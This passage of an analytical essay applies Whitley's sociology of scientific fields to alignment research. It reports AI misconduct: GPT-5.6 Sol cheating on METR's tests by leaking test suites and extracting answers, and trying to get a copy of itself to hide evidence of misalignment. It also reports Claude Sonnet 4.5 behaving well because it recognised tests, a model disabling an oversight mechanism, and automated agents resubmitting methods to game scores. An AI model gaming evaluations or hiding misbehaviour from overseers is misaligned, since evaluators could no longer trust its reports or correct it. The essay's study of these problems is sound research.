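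Whitley's scheme would probably give both fields high functional dependence and miss this difference, which affects careers. A young physicist who wants to lead a group has to persuade other physicists to approve a plan for an experiment whose equipment may cost between half a million and a million euros. A young biologist needs a promising gene or protein and some preliminary results as well as a plan. If she found the gene or protein while working in someone else's group, she has to negotiate for the right to take it with her.

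Researchers can say how uncertain their own projects are, but they have no scale for reporting how much they depend on colleagues, and they cannot average the uncertainty of everyone else's projects. Such an average might not mean much, because Gläser and colleagues found in earlier studies that technical uncertainty varied strongly between projects within both atomic physics and evolutionary developmental biology.

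In his related conference paper, Gläser suggests more concrete variables. Resource intensity is the amount of equipment, material and infrastructure that a project needs. To find out how much a researcher depends on grants, an interviewer can ask what the researcher must pay for at the start of a typical project and who usually provides the money. Codification is how clear and standardised a field's theories and language are. Decomposability is how easily a project can be divided into steps for different people. Dividing projects this way allows researchers to specialise and to run several projects at once. A project's typical duration matters because grants and temporary jobs may end before there is anything to publish.

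These variables are easier to ask about, but they still require judgement. Gläser and colleagues had to decide from their interviews whether codification in plant biology was low, medium or high, and they chose medium. Whitley's properties are also still useful, because someone who wants to know whether a field will divide into schools may not need the finer detail required to explain why biologists negotiate over genes. Gläser and colleagues accept that researchers could combine detailed variables into broader categories later, and they still regard Whitley's theory as a model of how to compare fields.

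Asking people to compare fields partly solves the problem of scale. Pfeffer describes a 1972 survey in which Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon asked academics in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science to rank seven fields by how much their members agreed on theory and method. The respondents' rankings were fairly consistent. Other researchers then looked for signs of agreement in documents. They reasoned that people who agree on concepts spend less time explaining them and should therefore write shorter dissertations and abstracts. Departments in such fields should also be able to teach longer chains of courses, each requiring the one before. A scale built from indicators like these correlated at more than 0.8 with the survey rankings.

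This correlation rests on only seven fields, and the academics may have ranked them partly by prestige. The indicators also measure overall agreement, without separating agreement on methods from agreement on priorities. They would be little help with a young specialism that has few degree courses of its own. Still, the indicators show that observers can place fields in a plausible order even when they cannot give any one field an absolute score. The problem of averages is also smaller when observers study a narrower unit, as Vakkari did when he separated information retrieval from the rest of library and information science.

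### Whether the explanations are circular

Even a well-measured type may explain little. Jenny Fry and Sanna Talja used Whitley's theory in 2007 to explain why researchers in different fields produce and use different digital resources, such as mailing lists and web pages. Kaltenbrunner (2015), in *Reflexive inertia*, a doctoral thesis on digital scholarship, criticises this study and similar ones as somewhat circular. They commonly conclude that the more empirical branches of the humanities and social sciences will be quick to adopt data-intensive methods, which comes close to predicting that people who already work with data will go on doing so. This conclusion also ignores the possibility that new tools will change the field. Kaltenbrunner cites other critics who similarly complain that Whitley's theory is static.

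The problem is worst when someone uses the same fact both as evidence for a type and as what the type explains. Suppose an observer infers that machine ethics is a polycentric oligarchy because its researchers form clusters, then explains the clusters by saying that polycentric oligarchies have them, which only renames the clusters. To learn something, the observer would have to classify the field by other facts, such as who controls the posts, and then predict something they had not yet looked at, such as whether young researchers change topic when a leader retires.

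Whitley's theory can be tested this way because it explains the four properties by conditions that an observer can check separately. If a second large funder enters a field and nothing else changes, strategic dependence should fall. If it doesn't, the theory has failed in that case. The static character of the types is therefore more the fault of studies that examine a field only once than of the theory.

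Kaltenbrunner combined Whitley's theory with research on infrastructure to study change as it happened. He followed literary scholars from 26 European countries who built a shared database on neglected women writers, hoping to revise the history of literature between 1700 and 1900. In Whitley's terms, literary studies is a fragmented adhocracy. Scholars choose their own research questions, and universities reward them for books they write alone. If these rewards govern how people work, a shared database alone should not make them rely on one another.

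The database would only become useful once people had entered, checked and harmonised a large amount of information. Kaltenbrunner found that many of the professors regarded this as a technical chore that took time away from their real work, and they often left it to student assistants. Several of the students developed their own research questions from handling the data, while most of the senior scholars had not worked the database into their research even after a few years.

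This explanation is not circular, because the rewards existed before the database did and the project could have turned out differently. This is only one case, and busy professors might neglect data entry in any field. But it suggests that a shared resource raises functional dependence only if researchers can earn a reputation by contributing to it. The students' experience also suggests that a field may change first among people who have not yet built careers on the old way of working.

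### Whether fragmentation is a fault

In the 1990s, organisation scholars argued bitterly about whether calling a field "fragmented" should count as a criticism. Pfeffer held that knowledge cannot advance without some agreement, and that fragmentation perpetuates itself. High rejection rates waste a lot of effort, and ambitious people spend time on useful connections instead of research. Money and talent are spread thinly, which makes it harder to form the large networks that might produce agreement. He also feared a takeover from outside. Organisation scholars cited economists all the time, but economists hardly ever cited them.

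Pfeffer distinguished disagreement about which questions matter, disagreement about measurement, methods and theories, and disagreement about the rules for deciding which approaches work. He thought a field could have many theories and methods without harm if its members agreed on the basic questions and on some way of discarding approaches that failed. In his view, organisation scholars agreed on neither.

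More troublingly, Pfeffer thought that elites create much of the agreement in a field by reserving the best posts for people who conform. One of his examples is Robert Reich, who advised President-elect Clinton on economic policy in 1992. Economists objected that Reich was a lawyer without a doctorate in economics, and this criticism had helped to keep him from a tenured professorship at Harvard. Pfeffer suspected that close-knit groups had produced the agreement in economics and political science by taking over positions of power and imposing their views, though he presented this as an impression that historians should check.

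Van Maanen (1995), an ethnographer of organisations, replied to Pfeffer in *Style as theory*, an address to the same association a year later. He objected to the call to narrow the field's topics and theories, and argued that theories persuade people partly through the way they are written. His main example was Karl Weick, whose suggestive, essay-like work on organising has been very influential but would be hard to fit into a standard format. A field that enforced one style might lose work of this kind. Pfeffer (1995) answered in *Mortality, Reproducibility, and the Persistence of Styles of Theory*.

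Van Maanen had good reason to worry about who would set the standards, because if agreement comes from an elite's control over jobs, the elite's favourite methods may prevail whether or not they are the best. But an appeal to style does not help a reader choose between two well-written theories that contradict each other, and this was a large part of Pfeffer's complaint.

Whitley's theory also suggests that an elite can make people work on the same problems but cannot make their results less ambiguous. Organisation studies would then come to resemble a partitioned bureaucracy such as economics, the discipline with which Pfeffer most often compared it. Pfeffer's remedy might therefore have won organisation scholars more money and influence without making their knowledge much more cumulative.

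More than ten years after the debate, *Making a life in the field of organization science* (2007) described a field where many different approaches still flourished. This fits Pfeffer's claim that fragmentation perpetuates itself and Whitley's view that a fragmented adhocracy can be stable. The description counts somewhat against the warning of a takeover, at least over that period.

Whether fragmentation is a fault seems to depend on what people need the results for. Organisation scholars can leave a dispute about theory open for decades with little effect on anyone else. If a company must decide next month whether an AI model is safe to release, and alignment researchers disagree about how to interpret the tests, the company will have to decide without their help or pick the interpretation it prefers.

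### Indicators for alignment research

There is no established way to measure Whitley's properties in alignment research. The indicators in the table are a proposal, adapted from Gläser's interview questions and from the studies that Pfeffer reviews.

| Property | Indicator | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical uncertainty | Whether separate teams that study the same model reach the same conclusion | They often disagree about what the results show | They usually agree |
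| Technical uncertainty | Whether researchers mean the same thing by central terms such as "deception" | Each team needs its own definition | Most teams use one definition without discussion |
| Strategic uncertainty | Which problems researchers call most important when asked separately | Most answers come from only one person | Most people name the same few problems |
| Functional dependence | Whether researchers can publish respected work without using other teams' results, methods or data | They rarely can | They often can |
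| Functional dependence | Whether researchers expect someone else to solve their problem first | They worry about it and watch their rivals | They seldom think about it |
| Strategic dependence | What happens to researchers when leading colleagues reject their approach | They change topic or leave the field | They find support elsewhere and continue |

Technical uncertainty depends on whether teams agree on conclusions, not just on measurements. Two teams might both find that a model gives false answers in 12 per cent of trials, but one might conclude that the model was attempting to deceive and the other that it failed to understand the question. Technical uncertainty would then still be high, even though the measurement was reliable.

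Strategic uncertainty in alignment can be compared with that in organisational research. Pfeffer cites a 1982 study that asked 105 people what organisational researchers most needed to study over the next ten to fifteen years. Of their 146 suggestions, 106 came from only one person each. If alignment researchers gave similarly scattered answers, their strategic uncertainty would clearly be high. Asking what they would work on if money were no concern would help keep their answers from simply following a funder's priorities.

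Functional dependence is easy to overestimate because many alignment researchers use the same publicly available language models and software libraries. Other AI researchers made most of these, so using them shows dependence on AI research in general. The rating should be based on whether alignment researchers need each other's findings or techniques, and whether the colleagues they rely on belong to the same research agenda or a different one. If interpretability researchers rely only on each other, functional dependence may be high within the agenda and low across the field, so it is better to rate each agenda separately before rating the field as a whole.

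Strategic dependence is dependence on colleagues, which is difficult to separate from dependence on an employer. In automotive engineering, one of the four fields that Gläser and colleagues compared, companies have much authority over research, and their funding does not go through peer review. An engineer whose project a car company turns down has not necessarily lost the respect of other engineers. Similarly, a frontier lab might end an alignment project because senior researchers thought the approach was wrong or because managers wanted the computing power for a product. Only the first reason is a case of strategic dependence. The number of funders is one of the causes of strategic dependence, so an observer who used it as the measure could not test whether concentrated funding affects that dependence.

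Ratings of "high" and "low" are relative to other fields. Management studies and information retrieval are convenient reference points because Whitley and Vakkari place them at opposite ends for both technical uncertainty and functional dependence. Whitley's theory also provides a check on the ratings. If alignment research were rated high on both, either the field would be in transition or one of the indicators would probably be measuring the wrong thing, such as shared tools.

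## How uncertain alignment research is about its methods and its priorities

Alignment researchers run most of their experiments on software, so they can repeat one another's work more easily than a plant biologist can. But repeating a result does not establish what it means. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen separates results reproducibility, where a second team gets statistically similar values, from inferential reproducibility, where researchers who vary the experiment still reach the same wider conclusion. He thinks AI research does comparatively well on results reproducibility, though less well than it seems to, and has more trouble with inferential reproducibility. Technical task uncertainty depends heavily on inferential reproducibility.

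### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's capability by its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbade. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed part of the secret test suite. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

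METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks.

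All three estimates come from the same runs but differ in how they treat those in which the model stole the answer. Counting such a run as a failure assumes the model could not have worked out the answer itself, while counting it as a success assumes it could have. Discarding these runs is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on this test.

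METR said that its testing had focused on capability rather than alignment. But the difficulty came from misbehaviour, so alignment researchers can expect to face it whenever a model can find loopholes in their tests.

METR's remarks on the misbehaviour itself show a second kind of ambiguity. METR found Sol's overt cheating and concealment reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in observed misbehaviour could therefore be good or bad news, depending on how well one already thinks models can hide it. METR's reasoning seems sound to the extent that models know when someone is testing them, but it leaves evaluators without a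 result that would clearly count as success. METR thought that ruling out evasion would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

Something like this had already happened at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, they saw misaligned behaviour in roughly 8 per cent of cases on the same tests. The true rate may be neither 0 nor 8 per cent, because subtracting part of a model's internal activity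 can have side effects, and the DeepMind team calls ruling these out a core difficulty of such work.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers hope to avoid this problem by looking inside the model. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from one layer to the next. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, because the model seems to spread each concept over many numbers and reuse those numbers for other concepts.

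A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to separate the concepts. It describes each list of activations, x, with a small selection of entries from a very large dictionary, and then tries to rebuild x from that selection. The entries are called latents. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, f records how active each latent is, S(f) is a penalty that grows with the activity in f, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few latents. Researchers then read the passages of text that activate a given latent and try to say what they have in common.

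Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to compare with a sparse autoencoder's latents. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress largely by the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. The team later admitted that it had not known how to interpret this measure. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but the team could not tell what a smaller error meant for someone who wanted to understand the model.

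In March 2025 the same team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reported a different sort of test. The task was to detect harmful user requests, which people might care about even if they had no interest in interpretability. The team compared a classifier that used only a few meaningful concepts with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of unfamiliar kinds. Some of these contained new jailbreaks, which are tricks for making a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Others looked dangerous but were innocent, such as a request for synonyms of words in a harmful text. The team expected the concept-based classifier to do better on the unfamiliar prompts because it would be less easily misled by accidental features of the training prompts.

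The results were the opposite. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single latent could not even fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe also did worse when the team trained it on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

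The measurements were clear, but researchers interpreted them differently. Smith and colleagues suggested that the model might have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder was working as intended and the probe had picked up a mixture of many concepts, or that the concept might exist and the autoencoder had failed to learn it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, offered a third interpretation. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe, because the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on a few understandable concepts. On this view, the result was evidence about the usefulness of interpretability in general, and only weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that if people justify the method on practical grounds,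 it should help with practical tasks, and that his pessimism rested on several failed applications as well as this one. He added that members of his own team disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved.

Other tests have mostly been negative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were also co-authors, so the paper is not fully independent of the DeepMind work. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the lead researchers described the paper's results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around the lack of a known answer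 by constructing artificial data whose true features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. This is the cleanest of the tests, but it is hard to know how closely the artificial data resembles a real language model.

The DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after the March tests. By December it had also replaced its aim of completely reverse-engineering networks with what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers now pick a problem that bears on the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They still regard autoencoders as useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, however, autoencoders did no better than a direction that Anthropic's researchers derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

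Technical uncertainty was high enough that skilled researchers at a well-funded lab worked on a method for most of a year even though their measure of progress could not show whether it was any good. But they changed course after they tried a test with a clear outcome, so evidence does have some influence in the field. Some interpretability researchers think the field mainly lacks such tests. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that interpretability needs criteria for evaluating methods rather than more methods, and propose judging a finding by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability.

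### Scheming and ape language

Researchers use "scheming" for a model's covert and strategic pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In the paper's account, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which her trainers took as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he recorded and counted every exchange, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim asked repeatedly for an orange, using 16 signs and no grammar. After Terrace published these findings, funders withdrew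 from the whole field.

Summerfield and colleagues attribute the apes' apparent success at learning language to excitement about an astonishing claim, researchers who wanted it to be true, reliance on striking anecdotes without control conditions, and the lack of a theory of what would count as language. They see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one experiment, for example, the experimenters told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. When the model then came across information that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The experimenters called this scheming, but it could also be obedience, since the model was following its instructions.

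Models' written reasoning raises the same difficulty. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers often read it as a record of what the model intends. In one study, researchers gave models a hint about the correct answer to a question. The models often changed their answer to match the hint, but mentioned it in only 20 to 30 per cent of these cases. Some researchers interpret the omission as an attempt to deceive, but it might equally show that the written reasoning is a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

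Summerfield and colleagues think scheming is possible in principle, because training often rewards something slightly different from what developers want and the text models learn from is full of human deception. But they argue that the studies do not support strong claims either way, which is close to a definition of high technical uncertainty.

Researchers who study scheming have a few good answers, one of which is that models now misbehave without elaborate prompting. Sol cheated on ordinary programming tasks, and OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. These incidents make it harder to dismiss misbehaviour as an artefact of contrived stories, although METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. They do not establish whether Sol had a hidden goal. Much of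 its cheating could be reward hacking, in which a model finds whatever behaviour earns a reward. Summerfield and colleagues compare Nim's frantic signing with reward hacking.

Researchers can also build a control condition. The DeepMind team describes an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to discover it. This experiment has a correct answer that does not depend on what the investigators hope to find. But success shows only that a method can find a goal planted on purpose, and goals that arise by accident in training may look different.

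A third answer concerns how much evidence to demand. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung applies the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that scientists should consider how bad each mistake would be when they decide whether evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. Missing a capable model that schemes could do great harm, whereas a false alarm mostly wastes effort and credibility. Someone could therefore reasonably take anecdotes about scheming more seriously than anecdotes about chimpanzees. This difference in harm is a fair reason for further research and precautions, but a weaker reason for saying in an abstract that a model schemed, because readers cannot tell how much of that claim rests on the data and how much on the author's caution.

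Dung's argument also implies that some disagreements will remain even if the experiments improve. He points out that words such as "harmless" and "aligned" combine an empirical claim with a value judgement, and that alignment researchers seldom say which values they assume. Two teams could agree about what a model outputs in every case and still disagree about whether it is aligned.

The evidence may also become harder to interpret as models change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, read aloud from a model's chain of thought that included the words "disclaim overshadow intangible". He then asked his interviewer whether the model had schemed. Hobbhahn takes the danger of scheming very seriously, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the ambiguity.

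### Alignment failures with a score

Technical uncertainty is lower where researchers agree in advance on what will count as success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find training methods that make other models behave better. They chose ten alignment failures for which other researchers had already published tests.

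| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States under pressure what it privately knows to be false |
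| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the code. The agent had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small target model, and a separate program scored the model. The agents posted their results to a shared forum, where the others could read them and extend the code.

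The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that improved from 40 to 70 per cent, with 100 per cent as the optimum, would score 0.5. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks. A method that scored 0.64 on one benchmark and 0.25 on another would get a total of 0.4, but one that scored 0.9 and zero would get zero, so agents could not do well by improving on only one test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions did not count.

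The agents improved scores on all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced the target behaviour in nearly all conditions of Petri, a test in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A single score would therefore have been misleading, and agreement between several scores is much better evidence.

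Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. In Anthropic's example, deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. But the people could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' figure is inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is probably more important. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

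On three of the seven failures, none of the human ideas both improved the score and left the model's other abilities intact. The people who proposed them had each published on at least one of the ten failures, yet they could not reliably predict which method would work. The benchmarks left much less room for conflicting interpretations of the results, but they did not make the methods predictable. The agents got around this by making many attempts, each requiring few resources, which is only possible when each attempt can be judged quickly and consistently.

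A fixed target lowers technical uncertainty because researchers settle what counts as evidence before the experiment. Once they accept a benchmark as a measure of sycophancy, they do not have to debate whether each new method has reduced it. They can also delegate the work, even to machines, as Whitley's theory would suggest. Information retrieval gained similar advantages from its shared test collection, and both fields tend to favour the problems that their tests cover.

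The benchmarks leave much of the argument unresolved. Some rely on another language model to grade answers, and that model can misjudge them. The version of the study on Anthropic's website has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and states that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works. The other version refers more cautiously to benchmarks and evaluations that people specify beforehand. The cautious wording is the accurate one, because people still had to decide that these tests measured deception or power-seeking.

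Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation itself.

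The largest omission is problems that have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, warns that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, where people struggle to tell good work from bad. If AI systems did this research, their results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither the systems nor their human supervisors noticed. A company might then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and restrict their claims to failures that researchers can already measure. They name scalable oversight as an example of the harder kind of work. The low-uncertainty part of alignment research is therefore limited to failures that researchers have already noticed and learned to provoke, which may not be the ones that matter most in more capable models.

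### Disagreement about priorities

A field can have many topics but little strategic uncertainty. Cancer researchers study dozens of kinds of tumour, but most would agree that a cancer deserves more attention if it kills more people or if a treatment seems achievable. Therefore, counting agendas cannot measure strategic uncertainty.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) catalogues many research agendas. Its entries give each agenda's general approach, some of the people involved, recent publications and a "theory of change", which explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer. The entry for pragmatic interpretability estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on it. The entry explains how lightweight tools for monitoring and controlling models could soon help with real safety problems, but it does not assess whether those researchers would do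 more good in AI control.

International statements do not rank research priorities either. The Singapore Consensus, which an international group of researchers published in 2025, sorts technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Few alignment researchers would object to these aims, but nearly every agenda fits under at least one of them, so they are too general to help a researcher decide what to work on next.

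Some of the variety reflects a shortage of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. A group could be in this position even if its members agreed completely on which directions mattered most. If agents like those of Chen and colleagues make experiments much cheaper, this source of variety may shrink, since researchers would no longer have to give up one measurable problem to study another.

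Interpretability offers better evidence of disagreement about priorities, because its researchers share training, tools and much of their literature. The DeepMind team thinks one more researcher would usually do more good by working on a measurable, safety-relevant task than by trying to understand a network completely. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive in two to five years. It is also sceptical of long projects without clear milestones.

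Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for the opposite emphasis in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which is sketchy and sometimes misleading. Complete understanding would be like using a proper debugger. It would let researchers distinguish a model that is scheming from one that merely behaves as if it were, and would be more likely to remain useful when AI systems look very different from today's. Gao also argues that ambitious work has ways to measure progress. For example, researchers can replace parts of a model with their explanation of what those parts do and check whether the model still performs as well. He concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, and that researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

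One commenter answered that full understanding is unattainable, because a model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind, and answering even one question correctly would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. On the other side, a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to asking for a theory of change in advance, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world and might have achieved less if they had considered only plans with a ten-year payoff. The example is a little unfair because it omits the many people who followed their curiosity and discovered nothing important. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both manifestos, holds that each gets something important right but misses something.

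This dispute depends on when AGI will arrive, how much it will resemble current models, and whether anyone can fully understand a large network. No experiment researchers can run this year will settle the first two questions, and the third may take decades. Researchers therefore have to choose between agendas partly based on forecasts, and reasonable people's forecasts differ widely.

Many people in the debate seem to agree that researchers should pursue several approaches, but they disagree about how many people should work on each. Gao's critic wants ambitious work to remain part of the portfolio and suspects that the two of them would agree on most practical decisions. The DeepMind team says that it is not asking anyone to stop. Smith and colleagues speculated that their field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, but there is no accepted way to calculate the right investment. Even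 researchers who use the same tool may value it for different reasons. Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems, and suspected that his DeepMind colleagues saw nearly all of its value there.

Evaluators also have to decide what to test first. METR tests mainly for capability because it thinks current models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophic loss of control, and it expects alignment to matter more as they improve. Someone who expected capabilities to jump suddenly would want much more work on alignment tests now. Asking researchers separately which problems are most important, as proposed earlier, would show how widespread such differences are. The published debates show only that these differences exist among prominent people, who may disagree more than the average researcher or just write about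 their disagreements more.

### Ratings for theoretical and empirical work

Technical uncertainty in theoretical work is high because, even when mathematicians can check a proof, it is unclear what the theorem implies for real AI systems. Summerfield and colleagues mention a mathematical argument that gaining power helps an agent on average across all the goals it could have. A reader can accept the mathematics and still doubt that it applies to a language model, because developers do not choose a model's training goals at random from all possible ones. The basic concepts are also in dispute. Theorists often divide alignment into an outer problem, specifying the right goal, and an inner problem, making the system pursue it. Dung notes that other alignment researchers have questioned whether this division is useful. People who disagree about how to divide up the problem will also disagree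 about what counts as solving part of it.

In empirical work, technical uncertainty varies with the question. It's fairly low for failures with several accepted benchmarks, where outsiders can verify an improvement and the main uncertainty is which method will produce it. It's high for scheming, for explaining what happens inside a model, and for tests that a model may recognise as tests. Whitley's scheme allows only two values, and empirical alignment research as a whole should probably count as high, because the questions that make alignment distinctive, such as whether a model that behaves well is hiding something, are mostly uncertain. This part of the rating could change within a few years if researchers find good benchmarks for harder problems, as Chen and colleagues hope to do.

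Strategic uncertainty is high among both theorists and empirical researchers. Among theorists it is probably very high, because a choice between theories of agency depends on guesses about systems that do not exist yet, and no intermediate result forces anyone to give up a line of work. Empirical researchers at least study the same current models, and several teams can take up the same problem when a new model behaves surprisingly. Dung points out that they also build on one another's results, even though it is unclear whether their field has a single, distinctive subject matter. But sharing problems does not settle which to work on first, and the dispute within interpretability suggests that even researchers who use the same models and methods can disagree about this.

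## How much alignment researchers depend on one another, and whose approval counts

Researchers who disagree about priorities may still need each other's results. One way to check whether alignment researchers do is to ask which parts of a paper would have been impossible if nobody else had worked on alignment.

### What a new paper takes from colleagues

Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers is a convenient empirical example, and the power-seeking argument that Summerfield and colleagues discuss is a theoretical one. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a version of this argument that describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated choices whose outcomes are partly random. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most possible goals make it best for the agent to keep its options open. They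 used mathematics from operations research and reinforcement learning to study a question from alignment. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued informally that agents with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

| What the paper uses | Chen and colleagues (empirical) | Turner and colleagues (theoretical) |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Earlier methods, summarised in a survey | Almost none from alignment research |
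| Concepts | Ten named failures, such as sycophancy | The idea that most goals give an agent reasons to seek power |
| Models | A commercial model for the agents and small models to train | None needed for the proof |
| Software | Machine learning software and Petri | None needed for the proof |
| Evaluation suites | Three to five published benchmarks for each failure | None, since mathematicians can check the proof directly |

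The empirical paper has the longer list of dependencies, but some matter more than others. Chen and colleagues could have replaced the commercial model with a competitor's and probably reached similar conclusions. They could not have replaced the benchmarks so easily. Their result depends on other researchers' measurements, because if the sycophancy benchmarks turned out to measure something else, the finding about sycophancy would be wrong. Turner's theorem would be true without any of the experiments in alignment research. It depends on other researchers mostly for their interest in power-seeking, and if they lost that interest, few of them would have a reason to read it.

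Some of these measurements come from researchers outside alignment. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, also work on hallucination and social bias, and computer security researchers work on prompt injection. A paper can therefore depend heavily on earlier work but only moderately on alignment research.

Alignment researchers have built some of their own tools. Neel Nanda started TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing a model's activations, and the UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. Such tools save a lot of time, and papers usually name them. But researchers can use Inspect without accepting any of the institute's findings. If Inspect disappeared, its users would lose some weeks of work, but their published results would be unaffected.

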